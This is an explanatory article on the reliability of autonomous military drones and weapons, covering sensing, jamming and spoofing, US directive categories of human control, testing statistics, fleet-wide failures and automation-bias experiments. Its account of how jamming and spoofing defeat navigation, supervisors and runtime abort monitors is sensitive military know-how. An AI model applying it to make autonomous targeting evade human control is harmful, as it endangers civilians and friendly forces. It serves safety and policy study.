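# Reliability of autonomous and unmanned military systems: human oversight, trusted models and verified sensor data

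## How an unmanned system senses, decides and acts

An unmanned military system is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with no crew on board. People steer many of them by radio while watching live video, and other systems carry out part or all of a mission using their own software. Armies use them to watch, to carry supplies, to lay and clear mines and, increasingly, to attack. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones now fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Nearly all of these drones depend on a continuous radio link to a pilot. The enemy can jam that link, so both armies have a strong reason to move work from the pilot to the software.

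The operational reliability of an unmanned system is the probability that it does its task, and does nothing forbidden, for a stated time under stated field conditions. It depends on accurate sensors and on software that interprets their data correctly. Both will sometimes fail, so reliability also depends on a person or device that can stop an attack in time.

### One drone, from launch to impact

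A hypothetical example is a small four-rotor drone with an explosive charge, of the kind a pilot flies through a video headset (a first-person-view or FPV drone). In this scenario, a reconnaissance crew has reported an enemy self-propelled gun beside a treeline ten kilometres away, with a jammer somewhere near it. The drone carries a satellite navigation receiver, motion sensors, a camera, a radio and a small add-on module with an image-processing chip. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that such modules give an ordinary FPV drone autonomous navigation and automatic target recognition. The continuous flow of data from all these instruments is the drone's sensor stream.

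**Navigation.** For the first few kilometres the receiver fixes the drone's position from satellites, and a navigation program combines those fixes with readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes. The pilot sees the video and a dot on a map, and can turn the drone round at any time. Then jamming drowns out the satellite signal. Spoofing, which replaces the signal with a false one, would be worse, because the dot would keep moving and look right. Without satellites the program must estimate position from the motion sensors, and errors build up quickly. In the simplest case, a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 450 metres off after five. Matching the camera picture against stored aerial photographs can correct the drift, as long as snow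 or shelling has not changed the ground too much.

The motion sensors also provide a check on the satellite position. If that position suddenly jumps and the motion sensors register no such movement, something is wrong with the satellite signal. Engineers can call a sensor stream verified once they have similar checks on its source, integrity, timing and agreement with other evidence.

**Detection.** Near the treeline, the camera becomes the main sensor. A trained neural network processes each frame, draws boxes around shapes that resemble the vehicles in its training images, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The software drops every box that scores below a set threshold. The operator sees the remaining boxes over the video and will notice a vehicle whose box was dropped only by spotting it unaided. Halldale's *Ukraine advances AI driven autonomous systems* gives a range of up to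 two kilometres for such recognition, compared with 300 metres before, but only in optimal conditions, which would not include a gun under netting in the rain.

**Identification.** The crew cannot tell from a box marked "vehicle" whether it contains the reported gun, a different gun, a farmer's lorry or a friendly vehicle. The network can compare shapes, but this helps little where both armies drive the same Soviet-designed models. Aircraft have IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question and answer by which friendly aircraft recognise one another. The imagined drone has nothing like it, so its crew has to rely on a shared map of friendly positions. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, includes a friend-or-foe function of this kind, according to CSIS. Such a map can mislead the crew if it is out of date or if the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong, and the jamming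 has already made that estimate less accurate.

A person must now decide whether to approve the strike. According to CSIS, a typical FPV strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The commander has a stuttering video feed, a box with a label and a score, the original report and perhaps a few seconds. He can approve, refuse, or ask for another pass if the drone has enough battery left.

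**Final guidance.** He approves. At 800 metres the picture begins to break up, because the drone is flying low behind a rise in the ground and the jammer is much closer to it than the pilot is. Before losing the picture, the operator locks the tracker onto the gun. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a research group that follows the conflict, describes this kind of machine vision as storing an image of the target and locking onto it even if it moves. In each new frame, the program finds the patch that best matches the stored image, and the autopilot steers to keep that patch in the centre. A simple tracker does not recheck what the object is, so if smoke covers the gun and a similarly shaped object stands beside it, the tracker can switch to that object.

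The system travels the last 100 to 1,000 metres unaided, according to a 2025 CSIS report summarised in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 20 metres per second, this takes five to fifty seconds, during which the crew may see only a frozen frame and be unable to intervene.

**Abort.** The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else to break off or obtain further input from the operator. When jamming blocks that input, the decision to break off is left to a runtime monitor, simple software that watches a complex system in operation and overrides it when it is about to cross a set limit. The imagined drone's monitor might end the attack when the drone leaves an assigned area or when the tracker's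 match score drops. These limits also depend on sensor data, so a boundary on the map gives no protection if spoofing has shifted the drone's calculated position. The monitor also needs enough time and space to break off safely. Thirty metres from the gun, it has a second and a half to act, and a drone that climbs away must still come down somewhere with a live charge.

### Who selects the target

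The Department of Defense classifies weapons more by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets than by technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The primer also matches these categories to the looser language of "loops".

| Mode | The operator's part | Common label | The imagined drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Actively controls the platform from elsewhere | Human in the loop | The pilot steers by video all the way to impact |
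| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual target or a specific group of targets | Human in the loop | The operator locks the tracker onto the approved gun, and the drone flies the last stretch alone |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can intervene to end an engagement | Human on the loop | The software picks the gun and attacks unless the operator stops it |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Activates the weapon | Human out of the loop | The software searches the treeline and attacks whatever matches |

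A human in the loop must approve each attack before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. The directive counts these supervised systems as autonomous weapons even though a person can stop them, because they meet its test: once activated, they "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

Jamming affects these modes differently. A semi-autonomous drone that loses its link after lock-on is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target while the picture was good. A supervised drone that loses its link becomes unsupervised unless it breaks off. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues distinguish two designs that are both called "last mile" autonomy. In one, the weapon makes the final selection within narrow limits that people have set beforehand. In the other, the drone operates autonomously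 only when the link fails, so it may fly many missions under human control before it first does so.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The department's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and it excludes a general class such as one model of tank. A particular gun by the treeline therefore qualifies, but any gun of that type in a given area does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and delays of 20 minutes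 are not unusual.

The hardware does not determine the category either. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can perform a whole mission cycle by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. Different orders or settings could move the same aircraft to another row of the table. The directive's general requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons and does not demand manual control of either. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as the imagined drone when the pilot steers it all the way to impact.

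### The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. No revised text appears to be public yet. CSIS wants the revision to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it runs on a munition or commands one from a server. Suppose a program behind the front combines the sensor feeds, selects the gun as the target and assigns the imagined drone to it. The drone then only flies to the target it was given. It looks semi-autonomous to anyone who inspects only the drone, even though no person selected the target.

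That gap exists in practice, but it is less clear that the present wording creates it. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets an operator has selected. No operator selected the target in this case, so a strict reader could already call the program and the drone together an autonomous weapon. The CSIS proposal would remove the doubt, but it would also cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Wood and colleagues give a reason to keep some categories separate. They argue that software that recommends targets to people raises problems of bias and of people handing over their judgement, while last-mile autonomy mainly raises problems of reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. Using one label for both could hide which checks each needs. Just Security takes a middle course, calling for clearer examples and a place for AI planning agents within the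 existing scheme.

Governments also disagree on this question. A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, spent three years on a common text. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records disputes over the word "identify" and a decade of disputes over "lethal", although several delegations stressed that a weapon can fit the description without being illegal. The group's chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.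 Austria complained at the meeting of fundamental last-minute changes. Turkey, in a statement that the United Nations also transcribed, said for the record that the references to control do not require constant direct human control in every phase.

Readers of war reporting learn little from the word "autonomous" unless they also know who or what picked the target in a given strike. Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy, and its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Accounts of Russian systems also conflict. Just Security relays reports that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia the closest, and in another that Russia is already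 fielding fully autonomous systems. A source in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that on the Russian side an operator still has to determine the target.

### Two ways to fail

An unmanned system can fail by not doing its task, as when a drone crashes into an empty field. It can also fail through an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack, as when a drone hits an ambulance. A single reliability figure may not distinguish between these failures, and measures that reduce one often increase the other.

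The detection threshold affects the number of both correct and wrong strikes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the imagined drone makes 100 flights with its software free to attack. In 80 of them the gun is where the report placed it, and in the other 20 the gun has left and another vehicle is there. At a low threshold the software accepts 90 per cent of the guns and 20 per cent of the other vehicles as targets, which gives 72 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones. At a high threshold it accepts 60 per cent and 5 per cent, which gives 48 correct strikes and 1 wrong one. The higher threshold therefore prevents 3 wrong strikes but loses 24 correct ones. Whether it is the better setting depends on what the other vehicles are likely to be, so a commander beside a refugee route should choose differently from one facing an empty steppe.

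The rule for a lost link involves the same trade-off. If the drone always breaks off when the link fails, jamming will stop most attacks. If it always continues, it will destroy more guns, but nobody can call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Reports that autonomous final guidance raised engagement success in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent concern only the first kind of failure, in which the drone does not hit its target. The trade-off does not always apply, because a sharper camera can reduce both kinds of failure and a spoofed position can increase both.

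The Department of Defense openly accepts the trade-off. Its definition of failure includes human error, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unforeseen situations. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon cannot meet the standard by never firing. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable" and leaves minimum thresholds to the under secretary for research and engineering.

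### Why past performance is a weak guide

Engineers gain confidence in a machine through verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the real task. Suppose the specification for the imagined drone requires its network to find 95 per cent of the guns in a fixed set of pictures. A network that finds 97 per cent passes verification. Validation still fails if the pictures all show clean vehicles in summer and the crews at the front have since welded cages over their guns. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

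A large training set is poor protection against it. The makers of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary film and computer frame rates, and doubt that it is enough. They concede that the developers probably chose the frames with care, and running time is a crude measure anyway. A buyer would learn more from a list of the seasons, disguises and viewing angles that the frames cover. A trusted model is one whose origin, contents, tested performance and limits of use are known and documented.

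Those limits make up the operating envelope, the range of places, targets, weather and interference for which a system has passed its tests and received approval. For weapons that need senior review, the directive requires new approval if the algorithms, missions, environment, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

In war, an unmanned system's operating envelope changes partly because the enemy adapts to the system's success. A factory robot's envelope stays mostly the same, since its parts wear out at measurable rates and nothing in the building changes because it is doing well. An article in the Army War College's War Room (2025) describes a series of adaptations in Ukraine. Jamming drove both sides to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, countermeasures to the cable were soon in development, and AI targeting came next. The imagined drone's success rate from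 last month therefore applies only to the enemy as it was then. Once the drone has destroyed enough guns, their crews will put out decoys or change the vehicles' outlines until the rate falls. This is why the directive's testing duties include adversaries who adapt.

An adapting enemy also tries to trigger what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts or checks fail at once. For example, the jammer by the treeline blocks the satellite signal, so the drone can no longer determine its exact position. It also blocks the video link, so the commander who might have noticed the error can no longer see it or stop the attack.

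## What probability and systems theory say about reliability

Engineers estimate the reliability of a system by combining reliability figures for its parts, such as the navigation, the detector and the person who approves the attack. The calculations are simple, but most assume that the parts fail independently and at constant rates, and both assumptions are weaker against an enemy who jams, hides and adapts.

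### Stages in series

The imagined drone has to reach the right area, detect the gun, identify it correctly and hit it. The illustrative success rates are 0.9 for navigation, 0.85 for detection, and 0.9 each for identification and final guidance. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.62. No stage fails more than 15 per cent of the time, yet the drone fails on about 38 of every 100 flights. Four equally good stages would each need a success rate of about 0.974 to reach 0.9 overall.

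Each number in the product has to be the chance that a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did, so multiplying averages from separate tests can mislead. Suppose each of four stages always works on clear days and works 80 per cent of the time in fog, and half the days are foggy. Each stage then averages 0.9, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.66. The true average for the whole system is slightly higher, at 0.70, but a commander deciding whether to launch in fog needs the success rate for foggy days, which is only 0.41.

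Errors also accumulate when software repeats one task many times. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes a model that inspects large items one image patch at a time. It classifies 95 per cent of patches correctly, but an item can need 30 patches. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. Neighbouring patches share the same light and dirt, so errors will probably cluster and fewer items will contain an error.

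The same formula applies to a campaign. If each mission has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an unintended engagement, again an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one unintended engagement over 1,000 missions is 63 per cent.

### A second check on the same picture

Human approval adds a stage to stop errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly nominates 5 per cent of the non-targets it sees. A supervisor who catches 80 per cent of those mistakes leaves 1 per cent of non-targets exposed to attack. Now suppose that spoofing has shifted the drone's reported position, so that a friendly vehicle appears on the map where the enemy should be. An equally skilled supervisor looking at the same map catches only 10 per cent of the mistakes and leaves 4.5 per cent of non-targets exposed.

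In practice, whatever misleads the software will sometimes mislead the supervisor too. If 5 per cent of nominations are wrong, 30 per cent of those are of the kind that misleads both, and the supervisor misses 90 per cent of that kind and 20 per cent of the rest, the share of nominations that are wrong and uncaught is 5% × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 2 per cent. A tester who had measured the supervisor only on clean video would predict about 1 per cent.

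Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write versions of one program and let the versions vote on each answer. This method relies on the versions rarely making the same mistake. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe how Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions and a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. A person and a neural network differ more than two programs do, so they may share fewer errors, but a fault in the camera they both depend on could still mislead both.

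Ordinary testing may miss joint failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails about once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

A supervisor adds more protection when they have evidence from another source, such as a second drone's view or a report from a nearby soldier. The supervisor may also need to check earlier in the process. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides AI-supported targeting into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines how precautions can reduce false positives at each stage. An operator who sees only the final location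 is unlikely to notice that someone put the wrong kind of object on the target list.

### Rare targets

Even a good detector's nominations can be mostly wrong if real targets are rare. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It detects 18 of the targets (90 per cent) and raises false alarms on 49 of the other 980 objects (5 per cent). Only 18 of its 67 nominations, or 27 per cent, are right.

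The general formula for the share of correct nominations is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. People tend to ignore *b*. They hear that a detector is right about 95 per cent of non-targets and conclude that 95 per cent of its alarms are real. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), which concerns the inspection of structures from images, describes this mistake as particularly common in the evaluation of systems that look for rare events.

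The illustrative drone would need a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent for nine in ten of its nominations to be right. In another field, computer intrusion detection, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning systems still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000. About 65 per cent of the drone's nominations would be right at the first rate, and about 95 per cent at the second.

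The share of nominations that are correct also depends on how common targets are in the area. Over a tank park where half the 1,000 objects are targets, the original detector makes 450 correct nominations and 25 wrong ones, so about 95 per cent are correct. A commander who learned to trust the detector there would trust it far too much over a village, where targets are rarer.

Developers often train models on roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. When real positives are scarce, developers reuse the few they have, and the model may learn the peculiarities of those examples. Holding some data back for testing gives little protection, because the test sets contain the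 same few examples.

### The supervisor's time

False alarms also take up the time of the supervisor who is supposed to catch them. If nominations arrive at three a minute and each takes 20 seconds to check, the supervisor is constantly busy. Checking the 67 nominations from the illustrative survey would take 22 minutes, 16 of them spent on false alarms.

Delays begin before the supervisor is fully occupied, because nominations arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly 20 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds at two nominations a minute and 90 seconds at 2.7. At three a minute, the queue grows without limit. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in 90 seconds, so the picture may be out of date when the supervisor sees it. The supervisor can check faster, drop nominations or let the system act alone, but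 each option weakens the check.

Designers can instead suppress alarms. Sparrow and colleagues describe a Tesla driver-assistance system whose radar produced many false alarms from stationary objects while the car was moving. The designers made the system ignore those returns and left the driver to avoid real obstacles. In two incidents, a Tesla in this mode hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. Sparrow and colleagues recommend matching the machine's error rates to a role that people can perform reliably, and add that the best design will not always give the person the smallest role.

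*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. If a weapon attacks every five seconds and a supervisor on the loop needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the weapon can make six wrong attacks, provided it carries enough ammunition. A stop button reduces that number only if the supervisor can react sooner.

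Scharre compares two radar-hunting weapons to show how much a weapon's limits matter. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while the Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both carried the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target.

### How many tests are enough

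The directive requires tests before a weapon enters service, and a tester has to decide how many. Suppose the aim is to show that a drone makes fewer than one unintended engagement per 1,000 opportunities. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single trial passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants *n* large enough that a drone right at the limit would produce a spotless record no more than 5 per cent of the time:

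0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 3,000. A single failure during the tests raises the requirement to about 4,700.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), 95 per cent confidence in this sense means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that this system is 95 per cent likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose a drone is either good, failing once in 10,000 trials, or bad, failing once in 500, and it has passed 1,000 trials without failure. Engineers who thought it 90 per cent likely to be good before the tests should now think it 98 per cent likely, while those who started at 10 per cent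 should rise only to 43 per cent. Zhao and colleagues warn against inventing a detailed prior belief just to suit the mathematics. Their method starts from a limited claim that an assessor can defend and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with it.

Stricter requirements soon make testing impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Butler and Finelli calculated that demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission would take more than a million years of testing on a single copy. Three thousand trials of a cheap drone are feasible by comparison, but at 20 a day they would take 150 days, long enough for both the software and the enemy to change.

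Either change invalidates the count, because the derivation multiplies the same 1 − *p* by itself 3,000 times. A retrained model has a new, unknown *p*. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same software version for all trials that support a reliability claim. If a developer retrains the model after 2,000 successful trials and the new version passes the last 1,000, those 1,000 alone support a limit of about 3 failures in 1,000. The earlier trials may still have some value, and Zhao and colleagues show how to include them when an assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related.

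Any such belief about an enemy is harder to justify. Suppose the software attacks anything covered by tarpaulin with a certain pattern, and that pattern appears by chance in one encounter in 5,000. There is a 55 per cent chance that 3,000 trials will never include it. An enemy who discovers the weakness can put the tarpaulin on every barn in the sector. The unchanged software's failure rate there then depends on how much of the tarpaulin the enemy can use.

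This also affects which tests are worth running. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that sample situations as often as they occur in use from tests that concentrate on dangerous scenarios. The first kind lets testers estimate reliability. The second may expose more faults, but the remaining risk is unknown unless testers know how often each scenario occurs. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such faults does little for a car's safety, but they deserve more attention in a weapon because an enemy can search for one and trigger it daily. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that representative sampling is possible for complex autonomous systems, because they expect the relevant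 distributions to be unknown even without an adversary.

The count is also only as good as the records behind it:

- **Independence.** A hundred passes over one parked lorry in the same light are closer to one trial than to a hundred.
- **Type of failure.** Three thousand passes over real guns give no evidence about lorries. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records which do not separate false positives from false negatives can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.
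- **Interventions.** If a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened otherwise, which introduces modelling errors of its own. An aborted drone attack poses the same problem.

### One model across a fleet

The calculations so far cover one drone or one supervisor, but an army may load the same model onto thousands of drones. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

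If each of 100 drones has an illustrative 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault on a given day, the fleet averages one fault a day, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more on one day is below one in a million. If they all come from one flaw that certain conditions trigger in every drone, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that all 100 fail together. The fleet with the shared flaw has no faults on 99 days in 100, compared with about 37 days in 100 for the fleet with independent faults, so a short trial would make the more dangerous fleet look safer.

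Scharre describes a similar failure in crewed aircraft. Eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, an interaction that testing had missed. He argues that people protect a force against this kind of failure because they behave differently from one another, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

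That protection weakens when the soldiers rely on the same source. If headquarters sends every crew the same wrong map, their different temperaments will not help much. Running several different models would reduce the danger of a single flaw, though the Knight and Leveson experiment suggests the reduction would be smaller than if the models failed independently.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

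The calculations treat failures as events whose probabilities engineers can estimate. Perrow (1999) argued in *Normal Accidents* that complexity and tight coupling make a major accident almost inevitable in some systems. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain his terms in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to correct it.

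Perrow developed the theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened correctly but stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

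The imagined drone has both properties in its last few seconds, because a single jammer can disrupt several parts at once and the crew has no time to work out why. Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would help, since each one adds new interactions. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

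If a system has any chance of failing on each mission, a failure becomes almost certain over enough missions. This is of little use to a commander without the failure rate, because a force would expect to wait 1,000 times as long for a failure at a rate of one in a million missions as at one in 1,000. The theory's more useful claim is that nobody can reliably calculate the rate beforehand, because the dangerous combinations are the ones designers did not foresee.

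A rival group of researchers replied that some organisations run hazardous technology with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. According to Dulac and colleagues, these researchers credited the low number of accidents to four traits: agreement that safety and performance are both top priorities, a culture of reliability that combines central and local control, systematic learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive redundancy. Some scholars have since proposed such organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents.

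Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into separate sectors, so they can correct a mistake before it causes a collision. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather. In war, safety competes with the mission. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and combat, so their claim that combat reduces reliability rests on individual cases. According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), Perrow himself answered that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

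Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic. They argue that he treated redundancy as the only engineering remedy, although designers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or remove the hazard. Shipbuilders can fit lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Similarly, a small search area, a short flight time and a single warhead would limit the damage from unforeseen faults in a drone.

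Some accidents fit neither theory. During the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Long continuous operation had made the software's timing inaccurate. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists understood the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it. The article attributes the failure to the distance between soldiers and software contractors. It also cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage, before any operator uses the system.

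High-reliability practices can still catch faults like the one at Dhahran, if crews report how they actually use a weapon and developers act on the reports. These practices help less when jamming and a software error combine in an unfamiliar way in the last five seconds of an attack. In that case, the limits that designers and commanders set beforehand matter more.

### The right human baseline

People also make mistakes in war, so a failure rate means little without a comparison. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that critics are wrong to ask whether an autonomous weapon is reliable, because reliability depends on the task and the user. He thinks the fair comparison is between people using conventional weapons and people using autonomous ones. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, also argues that common worries about autonomy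 overlook the larger process through which armed forces use weapons.

This is a better comparison than man against machine, because a gunner with unguided shells can identify a target perfectly and still hit the house next door. The weapon itself still needs testing, since the crew's performance depends partly on what it does after launch. The comparison also requires a choice of what to count. In an invented example, crews with ordinary weapons make 2 unintended engagements and destroy 20 targets per 100 attacks, while crews with autonomous weapons make 1 and destroy 80. At those rates, destroying 80 targets involves 8 unintended engagements with the ordinary weapons and 1 with the autonomous ones. But if the autonomous weapons are so cheap and convenient that commanders order 500 attacks a month instead of 100, unintended engagements rise from 2 a month to 5. A military planner may prefer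 the count per target destroyed, while people living near the front have reason to care about the monthly total.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Scharre argues that an autonomous weapon could fail less often than a human-controlled one and still carry a greater risk of catastrophe, because many copies could fail at once. If a hundred mistakes are spread over a year, commanders can investigate the early ones and change their procedures, but a hundred in one morning could destroy a friendly unit or start a war. Stadelmann and colleagues add that machines that match people's average performance still make different errors, so a crew's experience of human mistakes may not prepare it for the machine's.

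The result can also depend on which alternative the autonomous weapon is compared with. An autonomous drone may seem safe compared with unguided artillery but dangerous compared with the same drone when a person approves each target. Scharre uses human approval as his baseline, which is the harder standard for the autonomous version to meet when the communications link works. When jamming prevents approval during the attack, the commander has to compare the autonomous drone with the other available options, including choosing a target before launch, using another weapon or not attacking. Each comparison needs human error rates measured on the same task, with the same poor information and the same few seconds to decide.

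## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Researchers measure human error rates of this kind in simulations, usually by giving people a hard identification task and an adviser that is sometimes wrong. A supervisor can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. In the drone example, it would lead the commander to approve an attack on a farmer's lorry because the software had labelled it a gun. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable, which would lead him to refuse an attack on the real gun.

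### A robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to act as drone operators. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They were never told which answers were right.

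When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In a second experiment, 423 online participants reversed 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's appearance hardly mattered, since participants still reversed in 65 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Including the trials in which the robot agreed, final accuracy comes to about 63 per cent in the first experiment and 53 per cent in the second, and both groups would have done better without the robot.

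The participants had little to go on, however. The symbol was no longer visible, and they rated their confidence in their first answer at about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. Someone in that position can have good reason to defer to an adviser. Suppose a person thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the picture showed enemies, and an adviser he believes is right 80 per cent of the time answers "civilians". If their errors are independent, the chance of enemies drops to 23 per cent, so he should change his answer.

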